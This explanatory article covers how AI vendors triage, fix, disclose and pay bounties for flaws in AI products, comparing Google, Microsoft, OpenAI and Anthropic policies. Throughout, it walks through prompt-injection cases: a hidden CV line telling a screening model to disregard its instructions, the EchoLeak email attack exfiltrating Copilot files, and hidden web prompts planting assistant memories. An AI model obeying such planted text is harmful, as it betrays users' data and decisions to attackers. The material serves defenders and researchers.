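# How AI Vendors Handle Reported Security Vulnerabilities: Disclosure Timelines, CVEs and Bug Bounties

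## What happens when someone reports a security flaw in an AI product?

In vulnerability disclosure, a person who finds a security flaw in a product tells the maker, the maker repairs it, and the public learns that it existed. Companies that sell AI products (chatbots, coding assistants, agents that act on a user's email or files) have adopted most of the practices that older software companies developed for this: an address for reports, a team that sorts them, sometimes a cash reward, and a public catalogue of known flaws. Much of this works for AI products without trouble, but difficulties arise when the flaw lies in how a language model behaves and no single line of code is at fault.

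Researchers usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they report the flaw privately and publish it later, normally after a fix or an agreed deadline. Under full disclosure, they publish the details without waiting for a fix. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, the handbook of CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, argues for waiting because announcing a flaw that nobody can yet fix may help attackers until a fix is available. CERT/CC also acknowledges that no formula minimises the harm in every case.

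### Prompt injection, jailbreaks and ordinary bugs

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's question, and any documents the product has fetched as one run of text. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives a harmless example. A recruiter's software asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the candidate for interview.

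That injection is indirect because the text is in content that the model reads for someone else. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the product.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to break its own content rules in the user's own session, for instance by producing a slur or a forbidden recipe. It can look much like a direct injection, since in both cases a user types a crafted prompt. The important difference for security is usually whether someone else is harmed, as when the recruiter in the example loses control of a decision. A person who coaxes a rude poem out of a chatbot has mostly affected their own session.

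AI products also contain plenty of conventional bugs. Suppose the recruiting site has a bug, unrelated to the model, that shows any applicant's CV to anyone who changes a number in the web address. A programmer can eliminate the flaw by adding the missing permission check, then confirm the fix with a test.

David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, a much older attack in which someone types fragments of a database command into a web form and the database runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process marks some of the text as instructions and the rest as data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never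 have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

### One report, from discovery to publication

In an invented case based on the same example, a company sells Shortlist, an online assistant that reads CVs and books interviews. A researcher, Noor, finds that hidden text in a CV can make Shortlist book an interview the recruiter never asked for.

| Date | Event | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
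| 2 March | Noor finds the flaw | Nothing yet |
| 4 March | Noor reports it privately | All three clocks start |
| 6 March | The vendor replies | Time to acknowledge: 2 days |
| 13 March | Triage accepts the report | |
| 20 April | The vendor releases a fix | Time to fix: 47 days |
| 24 April | Noor retests; the vendor pays | |
| 12 May | The vendor and Noor publish | Disclosure window: 69 days |

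Someone who finds a flaw needs to know where to report it and what testing the vendor allows. A vulnerability disclosure programme provides a published reporting channel and a set of rules. If the programme pays for valid reports, it is called a bug bounty. Some vendors offer only an email address. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) looked for the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 96 of them (36%) had no reporting channel at all.

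Good rules also contain a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow them. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), the most recent official advice on these programmes, includes sample wording for the promise. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. It also suggests that vendors may forbid researchers to alter or delete data, so Noor tests with a made-up CV and her own recruiter account.

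A security report describes the flaw, its likely impact and the steps that demonstrate it. CISA and its partners suggest that the vendor respond within two to three business days through a channel separate from customer support, whose staff may overlook the report or accidentally reveal it. Acknowledging a report commits the vendor to little. Counting automatic receipts would make response times look even shorter, so readers have reason to check what a vendor counts as a response.

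Triage is the vendor's first assessment of whether a report is valid, new, in scope and severe. Many reports are rejected at this stage. Noor's could be rejected because another researcher reported the same flaw in February, or because the vendor classes the behaviour as a known limitation of language models. Shortlist's vendor accepts her report on 13 March. If the vendor measured the time to fix from that date, it would be 38 days instead of 47. Figures from different vendors are therefore comparable only if they are measured from the same event.

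Engineers then prepare a fix. CISA and its partners advise vendors to search for other flaws of the same class at the same time, and to let the researcher check the fix. In this case the vendor pays once Noor has retested.

The disclosure window, also called the embargo, runs from the private report to publication. Ninety days is a common default, though the reporter and vendor can negotiate. A long window is risky because an attacker may find the same flaw independently, and news of a flaw tends to leak when many people know about it. CERT/CC considers evidence that attackers are already using the flaw a strong reason to publish sooner.

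### What the CVE, the score and the advisory are for

On 12 May the vendor publishes an advisory, a public notice describing the vulnerability, the affected versions and the remedy. Customers' security teams act on this document. CISA and its partners want it to be free to read without a login, and to cover the root cause, any known exploitation and the traces an attack leaves. They also recommend a machine-readable format, so customers' software can process it automatically.

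The advisory cites a CVE, a public identifier for one vulnerability in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue. Its main use is to help different people confirm that they mean the same flaw. A vulnerability scanner, for example, compares the names and versions of software on a company's machines with published records. Without a shared identifier, the company might not know whether the scanner's alert, the vendor's notice and a news story concern the same flaw. Public authorities also depend on the catalogue. CISA and its partners describe CVE records as a prerequisite for the US government's response to vulnerabilities, and a regulator asking whether a company has fixed a particular flaw needs a way to name it.

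A CVE Numbering Authority, or CNA, is an organisation allowed to assign these identifiers within a stated scope. SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025) reports over 460 CNAs. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), many are vendors covering their own products, while others are research groups, national response teams or bounty providers. The programme itself imposes no disclosure policy or deadline. Whether a flaw like Noor's qualifies for a CVE is disputed, but in this example the vendor assigns one.

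A CVE identifier is weak evidence that a flaw exists. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs originating from one code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented CVEs had still reached the US government's database.

Most records also carry a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. Security teams use the score to decide what to fix first, although NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the scoring page of the US National Vulnerability Database, warns that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The base score describes the flaw in general and doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting it or how much a given company depends on the product. When a vendor withholds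 the details, the database's analysts assume the worst, so a flaw can score 10.0 because information is missing.

Those analysts now check less than they used to. NIST, the US standards institute that runs the database, used to score every CVE itself, even when the CNA had already scored it. NIST (2026) ended that practice in April, after submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) lists three groups that still get full analysis: flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws affecting federal systems, and flaws in software that the government deems critical. For the rest, customers rely mainly on the CNA's score, which is the vendor's own assessment when an AI vendor is the CNA for its own product.

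### Reports to AI vendors and reports from them

AI companies also find flaws in other people's software, and in 2026 that role has had most of the attention. The year's count of CVEs passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, cited a September forecast of 96,000 by the end of December. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, date the surge from April, when Anthropic introduced its model Claude Mythos Preview.

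According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company VulnCheck credits Anthropic's Glasswing programme with 442 CVEs by 9 November, only about half a percent of the year's total. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the growth in CVEs to AI-assisted searching by many researchers and firms.

In a Glasswing case, Anthropic reports the flaw and another company must acknowledge, triage and fix it. When Noor reports a flaw in an AI vendor's own assistant, the vendor must do that work. A company may be excellent at reporting flaws but slow to handle the reports it receives, so you can't tell from the total number of CVEs how it treats a report like hers. Tools that find flaws in bulk can also affect how reports like hers are handled, because they can fill the triage queue with reports.

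### Where AI products strain the process

Noor's attack does not work every time. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, so the same CV may work on Shortlist in one run and fail in the next. If it worked in 10 of her 50 attempts and each run is independent, an employee who tries it three times has a 51% chance (0.8 cubed) of never seeing the attack work, and may close the report as impossible to reproduce. *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a practitioner's blog post published on tianpan.co in May 2026, therefore proposes that researchers submit a success rate over at least 20 attempts, along with the exact input, the model version, its settings and the tools it could use. The proposal is not an industry standard, but it addresses this problem. The version matters because vendors replace models often, and an attack on April's model may fail in May for reasons unrelated to the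 report.

The same arithmetic makes a fix hard to confirm. David C lists the common defences: detecting suspicious text, training the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, and marking outside content as data. Each can make an attack less likely to succeed, but none creates the missing boundary between instructions and data. Suppose Shortlist's vendor adds such a defence and Noor's next 50 attempts all fail. If the true success rate had fallen only to 2%, she would still see that result about 36% of the time, and an attacker who sent 1,000 such CVs could expect around 20 interviews. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, she would need about 300 attempts without a success, and even those would cover only her wording of the attack.

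A vendor can also limit the consequences of an attack without making the model any harder to fool. If Shortlist could not book anything until the recruiter clicked to confirm, the hidden text might still get a good score but could no longer fill the calendar by itself. David C prefers such safeguards, which run in ordinary code outside the model, but they tend to remove some of the convenience the customer was paying for. A date in the "fixed" column may therefore mean that the vendor removed the cause, lowered the attack's success rate or reduced its consequences, and a count of days to fix does not distinguish between them.

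The remaining difficulty comes from where the software runs. With installed software, such as a coding tool on a customer's laptop, the vendor releases a new version and the customer has to install it, so the customer needs the advisory. Anyone can also compare the old version with the new. Shortlist is a hosted service that runs on the vendor's servers, so the vendor can fix it without the customer installing anything. In CERT/CC's terms, a cloud provider may be both the vendor, who makes the fix, and the deployer, who applies it.

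Fixing a hosted service on the vendor's side is convenient and protects every customer at once, but it also removes much of the practical pressure to tell anyone. Scanners have no installed copy to check, and there may be no version number to cite. An outsider who finds that an attack has stopped working cannot easily tell whether the vendor fixed the flaw, changed the model, or did nothing and the attack failed by chance. CISA and its partners ask vendors to avoid "silent fixes", repairs that the vendor never mentions. The standard objection to silent fixes is that customers are less likely to install an update when they don't know why it matters, which hardly applies to a hosted service. But customers may still need to know about a flaw after it is fixed. A recruiter who used Shortlist in March might want to know whether hidden text led to any of that month's interviews, and without an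 advisory has no reason to check.

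## Which AI flaws do vendors accept as security vulnerabilities?

At triage, a vendor first decides whether a report describes a security vulnerability. Few people dispute that a missing permission check is one. When the problem is a model's output or actions, the decision depends mostly on who is harmed. Vendors with rules for these cases usually accept attacks that reach another person's data or account, and usually exclude anything users get a model to produce in their own sessions. Their rules are less clear about attacks that only change the output another person sees.

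### What vendors had published by August 2025

The broadest evidence comes from Piao and colleagues, who found no reporting channel at 36% of 264 AI vendors. They took the vendors from product lists kept by Gartner, a market research company, in nine categories that include model providers, code assistants and data science platforms. They excluded companies that had only installed a chatbot on their website. For each vendor, they looked for a security.txt file (a standard file that gives a website's security contact), searched the main bug bounty platforms, and checked search results and the vendor's own pages by hand.

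This search produced policy documents for 168 of the 264 vendors, one for each vendor with a reporting channel. Of all 264, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% ran a disclosure programme without payment, and 21 (8%) gave only an email address or similar contact. Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI flaws or AI products in these documents, though about half of the model providers did.

The researchers split the AI passages of the 48 vendors' policies into 422 single-idea units and labelled each one to find out what the vendors accepted. Two of them separately labelled the same random 100 units and mostly agreed (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). One author then labelled the rest. The policies named a specific kind of flaw 140 times, and the researchers recorded each time whether the vendor had declared it in or out of scope.

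The table gives some of the results. Model extraction means copying a proprietary model by querying it, data poisoning means corrupting a model's training data, and a hallucination is a false answer stated as fact.

| Flaw named in the policy | In scope | Out of scope | Share accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
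| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on very few policies, so if one vendor changed its position on jailbreaks, the jailbreak figure would move by nine points. Piao and colleagues give the hallucination rate as 17% in one place and 14% in another. The 14% figure matches their count of one acceptance in seven.

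The categories also overlap. A vendor that accepts "unauthorised access to data" and one that accepts "prompt injection" may mean the same attack, so the table partly reflects how vendors word their rules. Still, when a policy described a flaw by the security goal it violated, such as keeping one customer out of another's data, the vendor accepted it in 29 of 32 cases (91%). Vendors were much less consistent about flaws described by what the model produced.

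### Proactive, silent and restrictive vendors

Piao and colleagues sort the 264 vendors into three profiles. They call 46 proactive because these vendors address AI flaws and give researchers some way to report them. Nine of the 46, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Mozilla, encourage AI reports and explain in some detail what qualifies. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, mostly add AI products or types of flaw to an existing list. The remaining eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, kept AI issues out of their paid programmes but offered a separate form or address for them.

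The 115 silent vendors, including Cursor, Zoom and Samsung, have a reporting channel but do not mention AI. They may still accept reports of AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code through its agent, although its policy did not mention AI. Of the silent vendors, 49 host their policies on bounty platforms that have added AI flaws to their submission forms. A researcher can file a report there but cannot tell beforehand whether the vendor will accept it.

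Of the 103 vendors in the restrictive profile, 96 had no channel for reports of any kind. Only seven, under 3% of the full sample, explicitly turned AI reports away. Tripadvisor declared attacks on its AI systems ineligible in 2018, the first mention of AI that the researchers found in any policy. The Brazilian bank Nubank described its exclusion of language-model applications as temporary.

Policies that mention AI tend to be better overall. Two thirds of them contained a safe harbour, compared with 18% of the others, and 65% committed to a response time, compared with 31%. This probably reflects the maturity of the companies more than anything about AI.

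The study covers only published rules, and a vendor may treat an actual report more or less generously than its rules suggest. The researchers could not see the terms of invitation-only programmes. Their sample leans towards established products and may not represent small firms that build on someone else's model. The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and policies in this field change quickly. Of the AI mentions that the researchers traced through archived versions, 70% first appeared in 2023 and 2024.

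### Judging a flaw by its effect or by its cause

Piao and colleagues find two opposing views behind these policies. One view treats AI flaws like any others, because a vulnerability is whatever breaks the security a product is supposed to provide. If an attacker can read a customer's files, the vendor should fix the problem and pay for the report, whether the attacker used SQL injection or prompt injection. A vendor that takes this view needs no AI section in its policy. This may be why 82% of vendors lack one, though some may simply not have written one yet. On this view, AI differs from other software mostly because people expect it to prevent more kinds of harm. For example, they may expect a chatbot to refuse to help with an abusive letter, but they don't expect that of a spell-checker.

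The other view is that model behaviour needs separate rules because engineers cannot patch it like code. To fix a jailbreak, a vendor may have to retrain the model and then check whether the retraining helped. OpenAI took this view in its 2024 security bounty rules, which described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI asked researchers to report jailbreaks and hallucinations through a feedback form, without payment.

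Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered AI reports until October 2025, drew a similar line between a security vulnerability, a loophole that needs a fix, and an abuse risk, a legitimate feature that someone can misuse. In one of their examples, an app lets people look up which of their friends use it. Google would not want to remove the feature, but without a limit on lookups a spammer could use it to build a database of users. The rules describe such risks as "often inherent to product features". Piao and colleagues took this phrase for their title and at one point cite it as a reason vendors give for exclusion. But Google used it to introduce a programme that accepted abuse risks and paid for reports of them, so a vendor can consider a problem inherent to its product and still want to hear about it.

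Nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection, so the separate-rules view is right about repair. But the difficulty of repair does not explain what vendors exclude. Prompt injection is about as hard to eliminate as jailbreaking, yet ten of fourteen policies accepted it and only three of eleven accepted jailbreaks. The obvious difference is that prompt injection usually harms someone other than the person typing.

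Eight vendors in the study said they excluded AI issues for lack of demonstrable impact, and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Five said the results could not be reliably reproduced, four considered the risk low, and only two said they could not patch the problem.

### The case for leaving jailbreaks out, and the replies

Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, give the fullest defence of an exclusion, in this case of jailbreaks. They explain that jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, so the harm is hard to assess. Google also pays the first person to report a bug, and its staff cannot easily tell whether a new jailbreak duplicates an old one. Finally, any model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing one achieves little.

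According to the security firm TecnetOne's blog, Microsoft made the same argument when the researcher John Russell reported several behaviours of its Copilot assistant. It answered that they crossed no security boundary and stayed within the user's own session.

The argument is persuasive when the model writes a rude poem, but weaker when its answer could help someone hurt people outside the conversation, for example by explaining how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Vendors have conceded this in practice. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (OpenAI, 2025) invited experienced researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of OpenAI's test questions on biological and chemical risks. A contest like this also avoids much of the trouble with duplicates. OpenAI had set a fixed target and anyone could see whether a prompt met it, so the company did not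 have to decide whether one jailbreak differed from another.

A more practical complaint is that attacks can be hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox add that Google's staff can't always repeat an attack even from a clear video, and that a failed attempt may mean only that the attack works once in a hundred tries. This justifies asking researchers for better evidence, but not excluding a whole type of flaw, since an attacker can also try a hundred times.

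Google considers a bounty program the wrong channel for reporting offensive or false content. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, ask people to use the feedback button inside the product, because it records the model version and context that the safety team needs to diagnose the problem. This reasoning makes more sense for a single bad answer than for a method that works reliably on anyone's account, since a researcher with such a method could include those details in a report.

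Vendors' rules appear to leave out much of the harm that reaches the public. Piao and colleagues matched 320 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, to vendors in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only 5% of vendors accepted such issues as vulnerabilities. The comparison is rough because the database relies heavily on press coverage, and a chatbot's false claim about a politician is more likely to make the news than a flaw that a vendor quietly fixed. The researchers recommend that vendors at least track content issues through a separate reporting system, but they do not conclude that bounties should cover them.

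### Changes since the study

OpenAI has moved furthest beyond conventional security vulnerabilities. On 25 March it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty, alongside its security bounty, for issues that create a real risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability" (OpenAI, 2026). Staff from both programmes triage the reports and can transfer them between the two, so choosing the wrong programme should not disadvantage a researcher.

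The new programme accepts third-party prompt injection against OpenAI's agents, including its browser and ChatGPT Agent, when the attack makes the agent do something harmful or leak the user's sensitive information. It also covers other harmful actions by an agent if the researcher can show plausible and material harm. Researchers can also report model output that reveals proprietary information about the model's reasoning, and ways around the controls that OpenAI uses to detect automation or enforce bans. Flaws that give users access to features or data beyond their permissions still belong in the security bounty.

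Both programmes still exclude ordinary jailbreaks, although OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for particular harms. It may also pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix. Problems without a clear fix are still hard to get accepted, as they were under the company's older position.

OpenAI also requires that an agent hijacking succeed at least 50% of the time. This gives triagers a practical way to handle the reproducibility problem, but the threshold is high. Noor's hidden text in the Shortlist example worked in 10 of 50 attempts, so it would not qualify, even though an attacker who sent the same text to a thousand users could expect about 200 successes.

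In October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn announced Google's separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program, which took over AI issues from the abuse programme and put them under one set of rules. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google's admission that the earlier scope "wasn't always clear". The most serious of the new programme's eight categories is the rogue action, an attack that changes a victim's account or data with a clear security impact. One of Google's examples, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, is an indirect prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door. SecurityWeek reports that one panel now reviews every reward and applies either the abuse table or the security table, whichever pays more. The rules on content hardly changed, and they still exclude jailbreaks and hallucinations in the user's own session.

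Microsoft has widened its bounty scope for severe flaws but kept most of its AI exclusions. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) introduced "In Scope by Default", which makes any critical vulnerability with a direct and demonstrable impact on its online services eligible for a bounty, even if the faulty code belongs to a third party. The change matters for products without a standing bounty, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of the assistant. Copilot's dedicated programme ran for only a month in early 2026 and was open only to participants in a hacking event.

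The consumer version has a permanent programme. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in October 2026, excludes content issues, cases where the model only appears to run code, and prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. It also excludes categories of flaw for which Microsoft is "actively investigating broad mitigations", which Microsoft could interpret to include many prompt injections.

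Researchers must report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, even flaws they found through Copilot. Piao and colleagues warn about this kind of arrangement because many AI products run on another company's model, and an outsider often cannot tell whether a fault lies in the model or in the software around it.

Anthropic and Meta both had detailed AI rules by August 2025. Anthropic invited reports on any safety concern with its Claude models. Piao and colleagues present it as the main example of a vendor that had extended its bounty to the model's safeguards, hoping that outside attention would improve them. OpenAI, by contrast, considered such problems unsuitable for a bounty at the time. Meta also encouraged AI reports but excluded behaviour that "cannot consistently be reproduced".

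Vendors still disagree about whether extracting a system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything, counts as a vulnerability. Microsoft's current severity classification for AI does not treat it as one. Google's abuse rules accepted such a report only if the prompt contained sensitive information. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in AI models, lists the extraction itself as a breach of confidentiality. Developers sometimes put secrets in system prompts, which makes Microsoft's position harder to defend.

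### Three cases at the boundary

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would not pay for a report that a user had talked a chatbot into writing insults its rules forbid. OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks that produce rude language or information anyone could find with a search engine. A report of a user extracting weapons instructions that are not publicly available would get more attention. Microsoft lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content of that kind among the issues it may investigate, but it gives content issues no severity rating and its Copilot bounty does not pay for them.

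Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the recipient's assistant pass private files to the attacker. Microsoft thanked Aim and told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw and that no customers were affected. Microsoft's severity classification rates an injection that takes another user's data as critical if the victim does not have to do anything, and as important (one level lower) if the victim has to click. Google lists an injection that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker as a qualifying bug. OpenAI's safety bounty covers the same kind of data theft from its agents, subject to the 50% rule.

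EchoLeak supports both sides of the argument about AI flaws. Microsoft could accept it as a vulnerability on ordinary security grounds, because it could have exposed someone's files. But Aim's researchers told Fortune that the flaw came from a fundamental weakness in the design of AI agents. If they are right, Microsoft closed one route to the files and left the underlying problem in place.

The hardest case is a prompt injection that only alters a summary. For example, a supplier could hide an instruction in a contract that makes the customer's AI assistant leave the penalty clause out of its summary. No data leaves the company and nothing in anyone's account changes, but the customer may sign a contract they would otherwise have refused.

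Microsoft's classification includes injections that only influence the model's output but assigns them no severity, and the Copilot bounty pays only for flaws rated moderate or above. The supplier's trick affects someone other than the attacker, so whether it qualifies depends on whether a misleading summary counts as a "security impact". OpenAI would probably want evidence of material harm. Google's abuse rules were more favourable because they accepted injections into tools whose responses feed decisions that directly affect victims. That wording seems to cover a manipulated CV score in Shortlist and arguably covers the contract too. The summary does not meet the definition of a rogue action in Google's newer programme, though it might fit a lesser category.

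Vendors have good reason to be cautious, because language models often write poor summaries without an attacker's help, and a vendor that paid for every misleading one would soon be paying for ordinary mistakes. A researcher can partly answer this objection by having the model summarize the same document with and without the hidden line. If the summary omits the penalty clause only when the line is present, the attacker caused the omission.

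Microsoft's own research also suggests that altered output can cause harm. Microsoft found that 31 companies in 14 industries had placed more than 50 hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. When someone clicked a button, the prompt instructed their assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft warned that such manipulation could bias advice on health, finance and security without the user noticing.

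These prompts go further than the supplier's hidden line because they target assistant memory, the facts and preferences that an assistant stores about a user and reuses in later conversations. A planted memory can affect every later conversation until the user finds and deletes it, not just one answer as a doctored summary does. Planting a memory also changes the user's data, which is much closer to what Google means by a rogue action.

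## What do bounty programmes pay for flaws in AI products?

Vendors advertise bounties of $100 to $172,000 for flaws in AI products, but the top of that range is for flaws that would be critical in any software. The advertised maximum for hijacking an assistant with a prompt injection is usually between about $7,500 and $30,000. Actual awards can be far smaller, and some vendors have paid $100 or $500 for reports of hijacked coding agents.

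### How Google prices an AI flaw

Vendors usually set a base award from a table, according to the type of harm and, in some programmes, the importance of the affected product. They then adjust the award for the quality of the report. Google has long done this under its general reward rules, and its AI programme of October 2025 does the same.

Google's AI programme covers a flaw only if interacting with a generative model is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Google would presumably use its conventional reward table for a missing permission check on Gemini's website, even though Gemini is an AI product.

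SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* describes three product tiers. The flagship tier covers the AI features of Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core applications of Workspace, Google's office suite. The standard tier covers the less central Workspace applications, the developer tool AI Studio and the coding agent Jules. The "other" tier covers most other AI features in Google products.

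The table below gives the main base awards. The two largest figures come from SecurityWeek. The $5,000 figures come from Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*, and the $100 figure from a weaker source, VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*.

| Category | What the attacker does | Base award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rogue action | Changes a victim's account or data | Up to $20,000 (flagship), $15,000 (standard), $10,000 (other) |
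| Sensitive data exfiltration | Takes private information without the user's approval | Up to $15,000 (flagship and standard), $10,000 (other) |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting, convincing web content on a Google site where other users see it | Up to $5,000 |
| Model theft | Copies a model's parameters | Up to $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the product working for someone else | $100 (standard) |

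The remaining categories cover lasting manipulation of a victim's AI environment, leaks of less sensitive data, and unauthorised use of features that run on Google's servers.

Google then applies bonuses for report quality and novelty, using the same multipliers as its general programme. Together, these can raise an award by up to half, for example from $20,000 to $30,000.

Suppose Noor, the researcher from the Shortlist example, finds that hidden text in a shared document makes the assistant in a standard-tier Workspace application delete the reader's files. Google's panel classes this as a rogue action, with a base award of $15,000. For illustration, let an excellent report be worth a factor of 1.2 and a new technique a factor of 1.25. (These two factors are invented, but their product matches Google's ceiling of 1.5.)

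$15,000 × 1.2 × 1.25 = $22,500

If someone had already published the technique, Noor would lose the novelty bonus and get $18,000. The same flaw in a flagship product would earn the full $30,000. If the panel decided that her attack only enabled phishing, she could get at most $7,500, even for a flaw in a flagship product with every bonus.

The flaw's category therefore matters most to the award: moving from phishing enablement to a rogue action quadruples the base award in a flagship product, while moving from a standard product to a flagship one adds only a third. Researchers can therefore lose a lot of money on borderline classifications. A false memory planted in someone's assistant, for example, could count as a rogue action or only as a lasting manipulation of the victim's AI environment. Google promises to pay the highest amount available across its abuse and security tables, which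 should help in such cases, but the panel still decides which descriptions fit.

Google appears to have left the AI table unchanged since October 2025, while repricing other programmes. *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google quadrupled the base rates for memory safety flaws in its Chrome browser. These flaws are programming errors that let an attacker read or overwrite parts of a computer's memory. A few weeks later, Google offered $250,000 for design flaws that give an attacker full administrative control in its cloud, according to *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward* (Arghire, 2026). That is more than eight times the most it offers under the AI table.

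### Microsoft builds report quality into the table

Microsoft advertised $250 to $30,000 for flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot during the hacking event of February and March 2026. It set the amount by type of flaw, severity and report quality, and did not divide the product into tiers. These rows show how the three interact:

| Type of flaw | Report quality | Critical | Important |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
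| Code injection | High | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| | Medium | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| | Low | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Improper access control | High | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| | Medium | $15,000 | $6,000 |
| | Low | $10,000 | $4,000 |
| Inference manipulation | High | $8,000 | $4,000 |
| | Medium | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| | Low | $2,000 | $1,250 |

Microsoft uses the term "inference manipulation" for attacks that alter how a model responds to a request, including prompt injection. It paid less for a perfectly documented critical flaw of this type than for a badly documented code injection. Report quality also made more difference for inference manipulation. A poor report of a critical flaw earned a quarter as much as a good one, compared with a third for code injection.

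Microsoft paid nothing for flaws it rated moderate or low. It advertised a minimum award of $250, but the lowest award above zero in the table is $1,250. It reserved the right to pay more than the maximum in exceptional cases.

If a report qualified for more than one award, Microsoft said it would pay only the highest. This gave researchers a reason to follow an attack as far as the rules allowed. A researcher might get $8,000 for showing that hidden text changed Copilot's answers in a harmful way, but $30,000 for showing that the same text made a server run the attacker's code.

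### OpenAI has raised the middle of its range

OpenAI's security bounty has the largest advertised total, with a top payout of $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). In *Rewarding defenders with bigger bug bounties*, an announcement that Targeted News Service carried on 2 November 2026, OpenAI said it wanted independent researchers to look for vulnerabilities its own testing may have missed.

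OpenAI now pays a base award of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product (ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the platform developers use to access its models). An exceptional critical finding can earn up to $100,000. Bonuses can bring the total to $172,000.

OpenAI had already raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*. The biggest change in November was higher pay for more common findings. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. For most researchers, this is worth more than a higher maximum, because few will ever find an exceptional critical flaw.

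OpenAI multiplies the base award for high-quality reports and pays larger bonuses to researchers in the higher tiers of its five-tier loyalty scheme. It also plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for testing new features. It applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting an award and promised to make up the difference on awards from the previous 30 days.

These increases apply to the security bounty, but prompt injections that hijack OpenAI's agents generally belong in its Safety Bug Bounty. Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit when that programme opened, reported a maximum reward of $7,500. A researcher could therefore earn several times more for a critical permission flaw in ChatGPT than for hidden text that made OpenAI's browser leak a user's private information.

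OpenAI pays nothing for ordinary jailbreaks but offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak of its biological safeguards, meaning a single prompt that gets past them on all of its test questions. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled this reward from $25,000 and turned the contest into a permanent private programme. It may also give smaller awards for partial successes. The $50,000 reflects the harm the company fears from a universal jailbreak.

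### Anthropic pays for security flaws and jailbreaks separately

Anthropic runs its security bounty through HackerOne, which hosts such programmes for other firms. Anthropic refuses a reward unless the report gives steps detailed enough for its staff to reproduce the flaw. This suits conventional bugs, but a researcher reporting an attack that works one time in twenty may also need to include many recorded attempts.

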